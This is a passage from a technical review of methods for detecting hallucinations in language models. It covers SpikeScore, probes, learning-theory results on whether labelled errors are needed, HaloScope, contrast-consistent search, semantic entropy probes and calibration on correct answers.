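Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, kept the SAPLMA probe but changed what they did with its output. After the model answers a question, their method, SpikeScore, continues the conversation with follow-up prompts until the model has given 20 replies. The probe scores each reply. The idea is that a model that starts from a false answer is more likely to contradict itself later, so the probe's score will jump up and down. SpikeScore is the sharpest such jump:

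SpikeScore = max over k of |sₖ₊₁ − 2sₖ + sₖ₋₁|

where sₖ is the probe's score for reply k. Three scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 give a value of 1.1, while a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 gives 0. Because the method looks at changes in the score, it can work even if the probe's scores are all too high or too low on a new subject.

Deng and colleagues trained detectors on one of six datasets at a time and tested them on the other five. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA had an average AUROC of 0.58, below semantic entropy at 0.67 and the best label-free method at 0.70. SpikeScore raised the average to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the next best method, ICR Probe. On the two smaller models, SpikeScore's lead over ICR Probe was at most 0.01.

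Much of this improvement comes from the conversation rather than the labels. When SpikeScore used perplexity, which needs no labels, instead of the probe's scores, it reached 0.72 on the same model, compared with 0.64 for perplexity alone. With another label-free score, it reached 0.76. Labels therefore added between 0.03 and 0.07. The method needs 19 extra replies for every answer it checks.

The paper also derives a lower bound on the method's AUROC, the probability that a random hallucination scores higher than a random correct answer. Suppose correct answers have an average SpikeScore of m and a standard deviation of at most 0.2m, while hallucinations have an average of at least 2m and a standard deviation at most 2.5 times that of correct answers. The difference between the two scores then averages at least m, and its variance is at most 0.04m² × (1 + 2.5²), or 0.29m². By Cantelli's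 inequality, the AUROC is at least 1/(1 + 0.29), or about 0.775. However, Deng and colleagues took these conditions from measurements on their own test datasets, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold on a dataset where the conditions fail.

SpikeScore also did well on answers written from retrieved documents. Trained only on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, it scored between 0.76 and 0.85 on RAGTruth, depending on the model, while SAPLMA scored between 0.59 and 0.63. Each score covers all of RAGTruth's tasks together, so differences between the tasks could contribute to it.

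ICR Probe scored 0.74 here on datasets it had not seen, but only 0.61 on question answering with the same Llama model in *OpenHalDet*, where it was tested on the datasets it had trained on. Different questions and labels could explain this. Still, when one detector's scores differ this much between two studies, a lead of 0.04 in one of them is weak evidence about which detector is better.

### From test questions to free text, and from one model to another

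Most of these tests transfer detectors between sets of questions with known answers, but users often ask for open-ended text. Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 answers from their seven question sets and used them to check individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities, films and other subjects. For comparison, they trained other probes on only 256 claims from biographies. The table gives average AUROCs over eight groups of texts not used in training.

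| Detector | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, no labels | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, no labels | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Last hidden state, trained on questions | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Last hidden state, trained on biographies | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Internal Variance, trained on questions | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Internal Variance, trained on biographies | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

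Probes trained on thousands of labelled answers had no clear advantage over token entropy. The standard errors are about 0.01, so most differences between the leading methods could be due to chance.

A probe scored lower when the subject changed, even when the type of text stayed roughly the same. On Qwen3-8B, the hidden-state probe trained on biographies scored 0.78 on other claims from the same set of biographies, but averaged 0.62 on claims from elsewhere. Part of that drop may come from the labels, because GPT-5.4 Mini checked claims from the original biographies against reference texts but judged the rest from its own knowledge.

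A probe works only on the hidden states of the model it was trained on, so a developer who switches from Llama to Qwen can't use the same probe on Qwen's hidden states. But they can keep the old model as a reader, as Obeso and colleagues did, by feeding it the new model's text and running the probe on the reader's hidden states. Srey and colleagues tested three readers on claims written by Qwen3-8B and found that a larger reader isn't always better. An average of three probes trained on the question sets scored 0.69 when the smaller Qwen3-4B was the reader, 0.67 when Qwen3-8B read its own text, and 0.62 when Gemma was the reader.

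This approach would also let developers check commercial models whose hidden states they can't see. But the readers that Srey and colleagues tested had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the models whose text they checked had 8 or 12 billion. It is unclear how well readers of this size could check the much stronger commercial models of late 2026, whose remaining errors may concern facts that the readers haven't learned either.

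## Why does a theorem say that labelled errors are necessary?

Trained detectors often lose accuracy on new tasks, so a developer may need fresh labelled errors for each one. True statements are much easier to collect than labelled errors. Karbasi and colleagues asked whether a detector could learn from true statements alone, and proved that for most collections of possible facts it cannot. They also proved that a detector can always succeed if its training data include false statements labelled as false, and concluded that such labels are "fundamentally necessary". Both theorems are correct, but most detectors perform a different task from the one the theorems describe.

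### Possible worlds as languages

Karbasi and colleagues start with an infinite numbered list of all possible statements. They use "language" to mean the set of all statements that would be true in one possible world. The detector has a list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, and can check whether any statement belongs to any of them. One candidate, K, contains the statements that are true in the real world, but the detector isn't told which one.

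G is the set of all statements the language model can produce. The model hallucinates if at least one statement in G is outside K, the set of true statements. If K is the set of even numbers, for example, a model that produces the multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does, because 3 is odd.

Detection is then a game against an adversary, who chooses K and G and shows the detector one true statement per step. The adversary may use any order and repeat statements, but every true statement must eventually appear. At each step the detector can also check whether particular statements are in G. It then either flags the model as hallucinating or clears it, and gets no feedback on its verdict. The detector succeeds "in the limit" if, whatever the adversary chose, all its verdicts after some step are right. There is no deadline for reaching that step, and the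 detector need not identify it.

### Learning a language from true examples

The game is a variant of one that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) compares Gold's game to the way children learn to speak, since children hear many valid sentences and few invalid ones. Gold's game has no G. The learner has to name K, and succeeds if it eventually settles on the right answer.

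Gold showed that a learner can identify K in any countable collection (one whose members can be numbered) if it sees every statement correctly labelled true or false. With true examples alone, it fails even on simple collections such as the regular languages, as Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*. Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with fixed memory can recognise.

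The difficulty comes from guesses that are too large. If the learner's guess leaves out a true statement, that statement eventually appears and refutes the guess. But if the guess contains all of K and some false statements, no true example will ever contradict it.

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed exactly when a learner can overcome this problem. Each language L in the collection needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of statements from L that no smaller language inside L also contains. The learner then guesses the first language on its list that contains everything seen so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. A language that lacks part of K eventually drops out. A language larger than K never qualifies, because its tell-tale includes a statement outside K, which the adversary never shows. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) stresses that it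 is not enough for the tell-tales to exist, because the learner must also be able to find them.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a collection in which L₁ contains all whole numbers from 1 upwards, L₂ the even numbers, L₃ the multiples of 3, and so on. They write that no detector exists for this collection, which appears to be a mistake. A detector could eventually identify any K in the collection from the smallest number seen so far. If K is L₆, for example, that number will eventually be 6 and stay there. The mistake does not affect the theorems.

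### A collection that defeats every detector

A different collection of worlds does show the impossibility. The true numbers are {1} in the first world, {1, 2} in the second, {1, 2, 3} in the third and so on, and the collection also includes one world in which every number is true. The model can produce every number, so it hallucinates in every world except that one.

The adversary begins by showing 1 over and over. This fits the world {1}, where the model hallucinates, so a working detector must eventually flag the model. As soon as it does, the adversary shows 2 and then keeps repeating 1 and 2. Everything shown so far fits the world {1, 2}, so the detector must eventually flag the model again. When it does, the adversary adds 3, and so on.

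If the detector at some point stops flagging the model for good, the adversary never adds another number. K is then a finite set such as {1, 2, 3}, so the model does hallucinate, but the detector never flags it again. If the detector keeps flagging the model, the adversary eventually shows every number. K then contains every number and the model makes no errors, yet the detector flags it infinitely often, so the detector fails in this case too.

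Making the detector wait longer does not help. If it flags the model only after a million steps without a new number, the adversary can wait a million steps before adding each number.

The problem arises only because the possible worlds include one in which every number is true. Without that world, a detector could assume that the largest number seen so far is the last true one, and would eventually be right. The world in which every number is true has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers also fits inside a smaller world. For example, {2, 5, 9} fits inside {1, 2, …, 9}.

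### Why detection is as hard as identification

Karbasi and colleagues' main theorem is that a detector exists for a countable collection of languages if and only if a learner can identify each language in the collection from true examples. They prove it by showing how to build a detector from such a learner, and vice versa.

Suppose a learner can identify K. A detector can then give the learner the true examples and use its current guess at K. At step t, the detector checks the first t entries on the list of all possible statements, and flags the model if any of them is in G but not in the guess. Once the learner has settled on K, the detector never flags a model that produces only true statements. If the model can produce a false statement, say number 5,000 on the list, the detector flags the model at every step from 5,000 onwards, or from when the learner settles if that is later.

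For the other direction, suppose a detector works. A learner can use it to test candidate worlds by treating each one as a language model. At step t, the learner runs a copy of the detector on each of the first t candidates, with G set to that candidate. It then guesses the earliest candidate that contains every example seen so far and that the detector classifies as free of hallucinations.

The examples eventually rule out any candidate that lacks a true statement, and the detector eventually flags any candidate that contains a false one. A candidate that survives both tests contains all of K and nothing else, so it is K. Only finitely many candidates come before K on the list, so after some step they have all been permanently ruled out, and the learner settles on K.

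True examples are therefore enough for detection only when the collection meets Angluin's condition, which few collections do. Producing true statements is much easier. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for every countable collection of infinite languages, an algorithm can learn from true examples to produce only new true statements.

A second collection shows that an algorithm can learn to avoid errors even where no detector can reliably find them. In one world every number is true, and in each of the others exactly one number is false. An algorithm that outputs an unseen number larger than t at step t eventually stops making errors. If 7 is the false number, for example, the algorithm cannot output it from step 7 onwards. But no detector can reliably judge a model that produces every number. The adversary holds back one number until the detector flags the model,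 then shows that number and holds back another.

Producing only true statements is easier partly because an algorithm can succeed without using most of the language. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a program counts as a successful generator of English if it outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on.

### What labelled errors change

In the theorem on labelled errors, the adversary lists every possible statement, correctly labelled true or false. The detector clears the model until it reaches a statement that is labelled false and belongs to G, then flags the model from then on. If G contains a false statement, the detector reaches one after finitely many steps. If G contains none, the detector never flags the model. Its verdicts are therefore eventually correct for any collection.

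The rule printed in the paper is slightly different and does not work. It flags the model whenever a label disagrees with G, including when a true statement is missing from G. If 2 and 4 are both true and the model can produce only 2, the rule flags the model for leaving out 4. Checking only the statements labelled false fixes the proof.

The repaired rule looks up the model's possible outputs in a growing list of falsehoods, which eventually contains every false statement. It doesn't use the true statements or the candidate worlds. If the model's only false statement is the billionth on the adversary's list, the detector classifies the model as free of hallucinations until that statement appears.

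The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about falsehoods that nobody has labelled yet. But in practice, a trained detector such as a probe learns from a few thousand labelled answers and then has to judge new ones. The theorem does not show that this will work or how many labels it would take. Karbasi and colleagues list the number of negative examples and the amount of computation needed as open questions.

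### Judging one answer instead of a whole model

The impossibility theorem concerns whether a model could ever produce a false statement, whereas most practical detectors judge one answer at a time. Karbasi and colleagues don't discuss judging single answers, which is easier, but their definitions imply that true examples alone are enough for that task in the limit.

To judge one fixed statement, a detector can call it false until it appears among the true examples, and true from then on. This verdict is always right for a false statement, which never appears, and becomes right for a true statement once it appears, as it eventually must. The same method works if G is finite, with the detector flagging the model until every statement in G has appeared. It can fail when G is infinite, because at every step some true statements in G may not have appeared yet.

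In the world where every number is true, this method eventually classifies each number correctly, but it is never right about all of them at once. After a million examples, for instance, it has accepted at most a million numbers and still classifies infinitely many true ones as false.

This method is useless in practice because it amounts to calling every claim false until someone has listed it as true. Nobody can tell whether a "false" verdict is final or the claim just hasn't been listed yet. Labelled errors help because a correct label of "false" shows at once that the claim is false.

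The theorem relies on infinite sets, but limiting a model to finitely many answers wouldn't make true examples sufficient in practice either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of up to 1,000 tokens. Because that number is finite, a detector could in principle judge a whole model limited to such answers from true examples alone, but it might need a list of every true answer the model could give.

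### What the model leaves out

Karbasi and colleagues assume error-free training data, unlimited computing power and statements that are clearly true or false. They argue that these simplifications make the negative result stronger, because if detection fails even under these conditions, it should be harder in practice.

That reasoning works for assumptions that help the detector, but other assumptions make its task harder. The detector has to succeed for every possible model and every order of examples, including orders chosen to mislead it. Karbasi and colleagues say that their results also hold when the examples are drawn at random, so misleading orders may matter little. A more important restriction is that the detector can learn only which statements G contains.

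Suppose one model answers "Paris" 99% of the time and "Lyon" 1% of the time, and another does the reverse. Both have the same G. Perplexity and semantic entropy depend on these probabilities, which G omits, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Adding probabilities to the formal model would not by itself make detection possible, however. Suppose the model that can produce every number gives 1 a probability of 1/2, 2 a probability of 1/4, 3 a probability of 1/8 and so on, whichever world is real. A detector that sees these probabilities learns nothing about K, and the adversary's strategy still works. Probabilities help only if they are related to truth, for instance if the model tends to give false statements lower probabilities. Experiments have to test whether they are related, and the relation is imperfect because models repeat some errors confidently.

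Other kinds of information can also make up for missing labels. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) describes work by Peng and colleagues in which the learner sees true examples, each with a record of the steps by which a machine accepted it. This makes identification possible for all the standard classes of formal language, including the regular languages. The same construction as before then produces a working detector without any labelled errors.

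Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, let the learner ask whether any statement it chooses is true. They proved that it can then identify every countable collection. An external verifier could answer such questions in a field where it can settle every case. Each "no" is in effect a labelled error that the learner gets by asking, so nobody has to prepare a labelled dataset in advance.

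Not every relaxation helps with detection. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* studies learners that may give several guesses at once. Two guesses are enough when the possible worlds are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all numbers. The learner guesses the set of numbers up to the largest seen so far and the set of all numbers, and one of the two is eventually right. But a model that produces every number hallucinates if the first guess is right and doesn't if the second is, so the detector still can't tell whether the model hallucinates.

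Limiting how complicated the facts can be may not help either. Wu (2025) shows in *No Free Lunch* that learning a model that does not hallucinate requires assumptions that fit the facts, and proposes restricting the facts to a class of finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of statements that can be true or false in every combination. The worlds {1}, {1, 2} and so on have a VC dimension of only 1, because a number can be true only if every smaller number is, but detection in the limit is still impossible for them.

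The two theorems show that a complete set of labelled errors is enough, while true examples alone usually are not. Some other kinds of information also work, so the theorems do not show that labelled errors are necessary.

### Does the theorem explain the success of human feedback?

The theorems only weakly support Karbasi and colleagues' claim that their results help explain why RLHF, which usually trains models on human preferences, has been so important for making models reliable.

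A rater may reject a true answer, so a rejection does not count as a labelled error. The theorem also assumes that every false statement eventually gets a correct label, but human raters see only a tiny share of possible answers.

RLHF also trains the model that writes the answers, while the theorem is about a detector that checks them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that, in the same formal framework, a model can learn to produce only true statements without seeing any false ones. But Karbasi and colleagues cite other work in which negative examples help a model produce a wide range of statements without hallucinating. That work is closer to RLHF than their own theorem is.

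Even the paper's examples are not clearly about human feedback. It cites Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a paper on formal mathematical reasoning to support the claim that methods such as RLHF use negative examples to reduce hallucinations. AlphaProof learns from a proof checker that accepts or rejects its proofs, so its feedback comes from an external verifier, not from people.

The theorem also leaves out refusals, because it treats a model as only a set of statements. *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations persist largely because grading rewards guessing. If so, whether feedback works depends partly on how it scores "I don't know", not only on whether it includes labelled errors.

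### Learning from pairs that disagree

Later work has studied feedback weaker than a label. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the learner pairs of statements. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, but the learner is not told which. Every true statement must appear in some pair.

Pairs of one true and one false example, without labels showing which is which, can be less useful than true examples alone. Suppose that either all odd numbers are true and all even numbers false, or the reverse. A single true example shows which is the case. But the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on fit both cases, so no learner can tell from them which one holds. Nor can a detector use them to tell whether a model is hallucinating. A model that produces only odd numbers is always right in one case and always wrong in the other, but the pairs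 are identical in both. Li, Jiang and colleagues proved that, when the data contain no mistakes, learners can identify strictly fewer collections from such pairs than from true examples.

Mistakes in the data can reverse this. Suppose exactly one number is false, say 7. If one of the supposedly true examples may be wrong, the adversary can show every number, including 7. The learner then can't find the false number, because the same examples would fit if it were 8. If the adversary shows pairs instead, every correct pair contains 7, such as {7, 1}, {7, 2} and {7, 3}, and only mistaken pairs such as {4, 5} leave it out. The learner can count how many pairs leave out each number and choose the number with the lowest count. This works for any finite number of mistaken pairs, even if the learner doesn't know how many there are.

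When people give preference data, they usually indicate which answer is better. Each comparison would provide a positive and a negative example if raters always compared a true statement with a false one and preferred the true one, but ordinary preference data do not meet those conditions.

### Mistakes in the training data

Most later work on noisy data concerns producing true statements, not detecting false ones. Bai and colleagues found collections for which an algorithm can learn to produce true statements from perfect data, but not if a single false example is mixed in. For other collections, the limit is two false examples, or three, or any other number. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) adds the requirement that the algorithm stop making errors by a step that does not depend on the order of the examples. Under that requirement,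 one false example does as much damage as any larger finite number.

Those collections are uncountable, meaning that nobody could number all their members. But Mehrotra and colleagues proved that an algorithm can still learn to produce true statements from every countable collection if the share of bad examples shrinks towards zero, even if they never stop appearing. A constant share of bad examples, even a small one, makes this impossible for some countable collections.

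Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection still works when some of the labelled errors are mistaken. It can fail if even one label may be wrong. Suppose each number gets a single label, at most one label is wrong, and only 7 is labelled false. The model can produce every number, so it hallucinates if 7 is false but not if 7 is true and its label is wrong. The detector gets the same data in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

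Real labels, such as those Obeso and colleagues took from web searches, contain many more mistakes than that. Their probes still worked fairly well because a useful detector only has to rank most answers correctly, whereas the theorem requires a perfect verdict in the limit.

### Allowing a limited rate of errors

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) uses a less strict theory, in which an algorithm may produce false statements forever as long as their long-run share stays below a limit. For example, an algorithm that errs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops making errors, but it has made only 100 by step 10,000 and 1,000 by step 1,000,000, so its long-run error rate is zero.

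Panigrahi and colleagues proved that allowing even this kind of error makes more collections learnable. For every rate above zero, some collection can also be learned at that rate but not at any lower one. These results again concern uncountable collections, since algorithms can learn to produce true statements from every countable one with only finitely many errors.

Karbasi and colleagues suggest a similar relaxation for detection, in which the detector only has to notice when the share of false statements exceeds some threshold. This helps if each world in the collection has at most one false number, because the share among all numbers is then zero and the detector can clear the model every time. The relaxation doesn't help with the worlds {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on. If only the numbers up to 10 are true, 99% of the first 1,000 numbers are false, and the share rises towards 100%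 as more numbers are counted. If every number is true, the share is zero. The detector still has to tell these worlds apart, so the adversary can use the same strategy as before.

Detection still fails for that collection if the detector is allowed to be wrong at, say, 10% of steps. While the adversary repeats the numbers up to n, such a detector must eventually have flagged the model at 89% or more of all steps so far, and the adversary adds the next number only after this happens. If every number turns out to be true, all those flags were wrong, so the detector's error rate keeps returning to at least 89%.

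## Can a practical detector do without labelled errors?

Karbasi and colleagues' theorems require a detector's verdicts to be perfect in the limit, and no practical detector achieves this. A simpler argument shows what any detector that examines only the model lacks.

### One model in two worlds

Suppose a model outputs the claim that the painter Anna Lindqvist was born in Lund. The claim may be true, or she may have been born in Malmö and every later text may have copied a mistake in an early newspaper profile. The training text is the same in both cases, so the model is too, with the same token probabilities, hidden states and spread of repeated answers. A detector that uses only these will either flag the answer in both cases or pass it in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

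The argument also applies to rankings. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.8 on some set of answers. If every right answer were wrong and every wrong one right, the scores would stay the same, but the AUROC would be 0.2 because every correctly ranked pair would become incorrectly ranked, and vice versa. A score computed from the model alone can therefore beat guessing only if confidence and truth are related in practice. They usually are, probably because independent sources agree on facts more often than on mistakes, but a detector that examines only the model can't check whether they are.

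Labelled errors on other questions don't settle the Lindqvist case either. A probe trained on a thousand labelled trivia answers gives the same score in both worlds, unless one of the labels depends on where she was born. The probe learns from the labels only what this model's hidden states usually look like when its answers are wrong. A birth register would settle the case because it differs between the two worlds.

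### Working out errors from known facts

The outside information can be a true answer and a rule instead of a labelled error. If the register gives a person's birthplace as Malmö, then Lund, Oslo and every other town are wrong, because a person has only one birthplace. This produces thousands of negative examples without anyone marking an answer as false. Such a rule also removes the obstacle in Karbasi and colleagues' theorem, because if every question has exactly one true answer, no possible world can contain all the truths of another plus additional ones.

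Many questions have no such rule. A composer may have taught at two schools, so one correct answer doesn't make the other false. A country's president changes, so a name that was right in 2020 may be wrong now. "Sweden" is vaguer than "Malmö" but also correct, yet a program that compares only the words would mark it as an error.

Everyday knowledge is especially hard to handle this way. For example, the fact that a knife is used for cutting doesn't make it false that a knife is used for spreading butter. *NegatER* (2020) finds likely falsehoods in this kind of material by fine-tuning a language model on a collection of commonsense facts, then using the model to rank new statements by how strongly they contradict what it learned. The method needs no examples confirmed to be false, but the paper acknowledges that some of the statements it picks will be true.

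### Errors manufactured from Wikipedia

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, used a one-answer rule to train MIND, the probe that Li and colleagues later refitted to correctness labels. They cut each Wikipedia article off just before a randomly chosen entity, such as a name, and had the model continue the text. They labelled a continuation correct if it began with the original entity, and a hallucination if it didn't mention the entity at all. The probe learned to distinguish the two groups using the hidden state of the last token.

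To test MIND, people checked about 3,600 sentences written by six open models. MIND's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the model, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT. MIND also took 0.05 seconds per response, while SelfCheckGPT took 15 seconds. However, the test sentences were also continuations of Wikipedia articles, so the test was close to the training data.

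MIND's rule sometimes mislabels true statements as hallucinations. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) gives the example of a model that continues a sentence about Marie Curie by saying that she was the first woman to win a Davy Medal. This is true, but the rule labels it a hallucination because the article named something else at that point.

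When Srey and colleagues tested MIND on three datasets, it was right only 51% to 54% of the time, although it had reached about 70% on held-out examples of its own manufactured data. Part of the drop may come from their set-up, in which Llama-3.1-8B processed text that other models or people had written. Su and colleagues had already found that a similar mismatch roughly halved MIND's correlation with human labels for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, from 0.49 when MIND was trained on that model's own continuations to 0.24 when it was trained on another model's.

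### Sorting an unlabelled mixture

A developer whose chatbot is already in use has plenty of answers but doesn't know which are false. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, designed a method that learns from such a mixture. It first subtracts the average hidden state from each answer's hidden state, then finds the directions in which the answers vary most. Each answer gets a score:

ζ = (1/k) × Σ σⱼ ⟨f, vⱼ⟩²

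Here f is the answer's centred hidden state, v₁ to vₖ are the k main directions, and σⱼ measures how much the answers vary along direction j. If hidden states had two numbers and the answers varied mostly in the first, then, ignoring σ, an answer at (3, 1) would score 3² = 9 along that direction and one at (0.5, 2) would score 0.5² = 0.25. The method labels answers that score above a threshold as hallucinations and the rest as correct, then trains a classifier on these guessed labels.

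The reasoning is that most answers are correct and cluster near the centre, while hallucinations lie farther out. If a model were wrong 80% of the time, the correct answers might be the outliers, which would reverse the guessed labels.

On TruthfulQA with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786. The same kind of classifier trained on true labels reached 0.810, and semantic entropy reached 0.62. HaloScope's lead was much smaller on TriviaQA, where it scored 0.774, compared with 0.760 for a measure of word overlap between samples.

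HaloScope learns from unlabelled answers, but Du and colleagues used 100 questions with known answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so after they set aside a quarter for testing and these 100 for validation, about 510 remained. The fully supervised classifier therefore had roughly five times as many labels as HaloScope. Their paper doesn't compare HaloScope with a classifier trained directly on the 100 labelled answers, which would show what the unlabelled answers add. Such a classifier might have done well, since Chauhan and colleagues' classifiers often needed only 100 to 200 labels, though they learned from confidence scores rather than hidden states.

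HaloScope can perform poorly even with more labels. In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues used labels for the whole training set to choose HaloScope's settings, and it still did worse than most of the detectors they tested.

### A statement and its negation

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, uses a rule of logic instead of a known fact. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The method pairs it with "Yes" and with "No", and feeds both versions to the model. A probe reads the two hidden states and gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. Training minimizes:

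loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains that the second term is meant to stop the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also have a loss of 0.01, so the total loss would be unchanged if the probe swapped "true" and "false" for every question. This is the two-worlds problem again, and the developer needs outside information, which known facts can supply, to decide which end of the scale means "true". If the probe classifies 70% of true statements correctly when its scale is the right way round, a majority vote over 25 known true statements will pick the right direction about 98% of the time.

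A more serious problem is that truth isn't the only property that flips when a statement is negated. Whether a particular politician would agree with it also flips, so a probe that tracked this could have a low loss too. The most obvious difference between the two versions is that one contains "Yes" and the other "No". CCS removes this difference in advance, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

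CCS had weak results in later comparisons. Srey and colleagues found that it was right 63% of the time on short factual statements and 57% on two sets of model-written text. Du and colleagues trained a version on the model's own answers, and its AUROC ranged from 0.51 on conversational questions to 0.80 on a reading test.

### Learning to predict semantic entropy

A probe can also learn from another detector's scores. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy and split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups. They trained a logistic probe to predict a question's group from the hidden states of a single answer. Only training requires sampling, so checking a new answer takes almost no extra computation. The probe can also work on the question alone, before the model has written anything,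 with slightly lower accuracy.

These probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. In one test, the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each question. LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although the probe had never been trained on questions with passages. This is good evidence that the probe measures uncertainty and not just the topic. BioASQ may be an exception, because the researchers suspect that recognising yes-or-no questions is enough for a high score on it.

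The probes detected hallucinations about as well as probes trained on correctness labels on familiar data, with average differences of at most 0.03 in AUROC. On new tasks, they did better in all six comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.11. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, while a probe trained on correctness may learn which subjects in the training data the model is bad at.

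Semantic entropy probes did worse than semantic entropy itself on new tasks, and both tend to miss errors that the model repeats every time.

### Using the model's own reasoning as a label

IRIS, which Srey and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces human labels with the model's own confidence scores. It prompts the model to reason step by step about whether a statement is true and then give its confidence as a number. A small classifier learns to predict this number from the model's hidden state at the end of the reasoning. Because the number is often wrong, the training target mixes it with the classifier's current prediction, which reduces the effect of isolated mistakes.

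The table shows the percentage of statements judged correctly with Llama-3.1-8B. The first column gives the best result from four ways of asking the model for a verdict. The last column gives the supervised ceiling, which is the accuracy of the same classifier when trained on true labels.

| Test set | Asking directly | IRIS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False (short factual statements) | 87.5 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
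| HaluEval2 (ChatGPT answers) | 63.7 | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| HELM (Wikipedia continuations) | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.8 |

Labels helped most where the model was least reliable on its own. They added six and nine points on the two harder sets, but only one point on True-False, where the model could already classify most statements correctly.

IRIS also failed on two of the models in HELM, which the average does not show. It scored 69.6% on sentences by GPT-J and 68.4% on those by OPT. Accepting every sentence would do about as well, since about 70% and 68% of them are correct by Su and colleagues' counts. The supervised classifier scored 83.5% and 82.5%.

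IRIS needs little training data. Trained on 32 unlabelled statements, it was right about 85% of the time on True-False. It scored 86% when the model wrote the 32 statements itself, half meant to be true and half false. One statement meant to be false said that Google's motto is "Don't be evil", which was true for years.

### Calibrating on correct answers only

A developer who wants to limit false alarms can do so with correct answers alone. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, collected 1,000 questions that a model reliably answers correctly. For each one they computed several label-free scores, such as semantic entropy and word overlap between samples, arranged so that a high score is suspicious. A new question's score is then compared with these:

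p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration questions)

If 19 of 999 calibration questions score at least as high as the new one, p is 0.02. A correct answer would look at least this suspicious about 2% of the time.

Checking several scores gives more chances for a false alarm, so the method uses stricter limits. With five scores and a target of 10%, it flags a question if the smallest p is below about 0.009, the second smallest is below 0.018, or any of the others is below its own limit, which rises to 0.044 for the largest. These figures leave out a small safety margin. If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate stays below the target with high probability.

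This works because a new correct answer from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of correct answers. The proof uses no information about hallucinations, so it gives no limit on how many the detector misses. Suppose one model's hallucinations all score higher than its correct answers, and another's have the same scores as its correct answers. Both models could have identical calibration sets and thresholds, but the detector would catch every hallucination from the first and no more than 10% from the second.

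This can happen with real detectors. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B, word overlap between samples had an AUROC of 0.86, but it caught none of the hallucinations at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The combined method caught 87% at the same false-alarm rate, and between 72% and 90% across three datasets and four models. Measuring these rates required labelled hallucinations.

The rates may also be higher than a developer would see in practice. On TriviaQA and CoQA, a question counted as free of hallucinations only if at least 18 of its 20 sampled answers matched the reference. A question with 15 right and five wrong answers therefore counted as a hallucination. The answers to such a question vary almost by definition, so a consistency method can easily flag it.

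Unlabelled answers can help with missed errors, but only if the developer knows how common errors are. If the detector flags a share F of new answers and a share a of correct ones, and a share π of answers are hallucinations, then:

share of hallucinations caught = (F − (1 − π) × a) / π

Suppose a detector flags 17% of all answers (F) and 10% of correct ones (a). It catches 45% of hallucinations if 20% of answers are wrong, but 80% if 10% are wrong. Correct and unlabelled answers aren't enough to tell which error rate is right, so the developer has to find it some other way, usually by checking a sample.

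Calibrating on correct answers also saves less labelling than it seems to. The researchers found their 1,000 questions by checking answers against a key. If 70% of questions pass this check, they would have to check about 1,430 to find 1,000 that pass. The other 430 are labelled errors, which the method discards.

### Where labels enter unnoticed

Many label-free methods depend on human labels at some other stage.

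| Ingredient | Where it is used | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (NLI) model | Semantic entropy, semantic entropy probes, a version of SelfCheckGPT | Whether one text implies or contradicts another |
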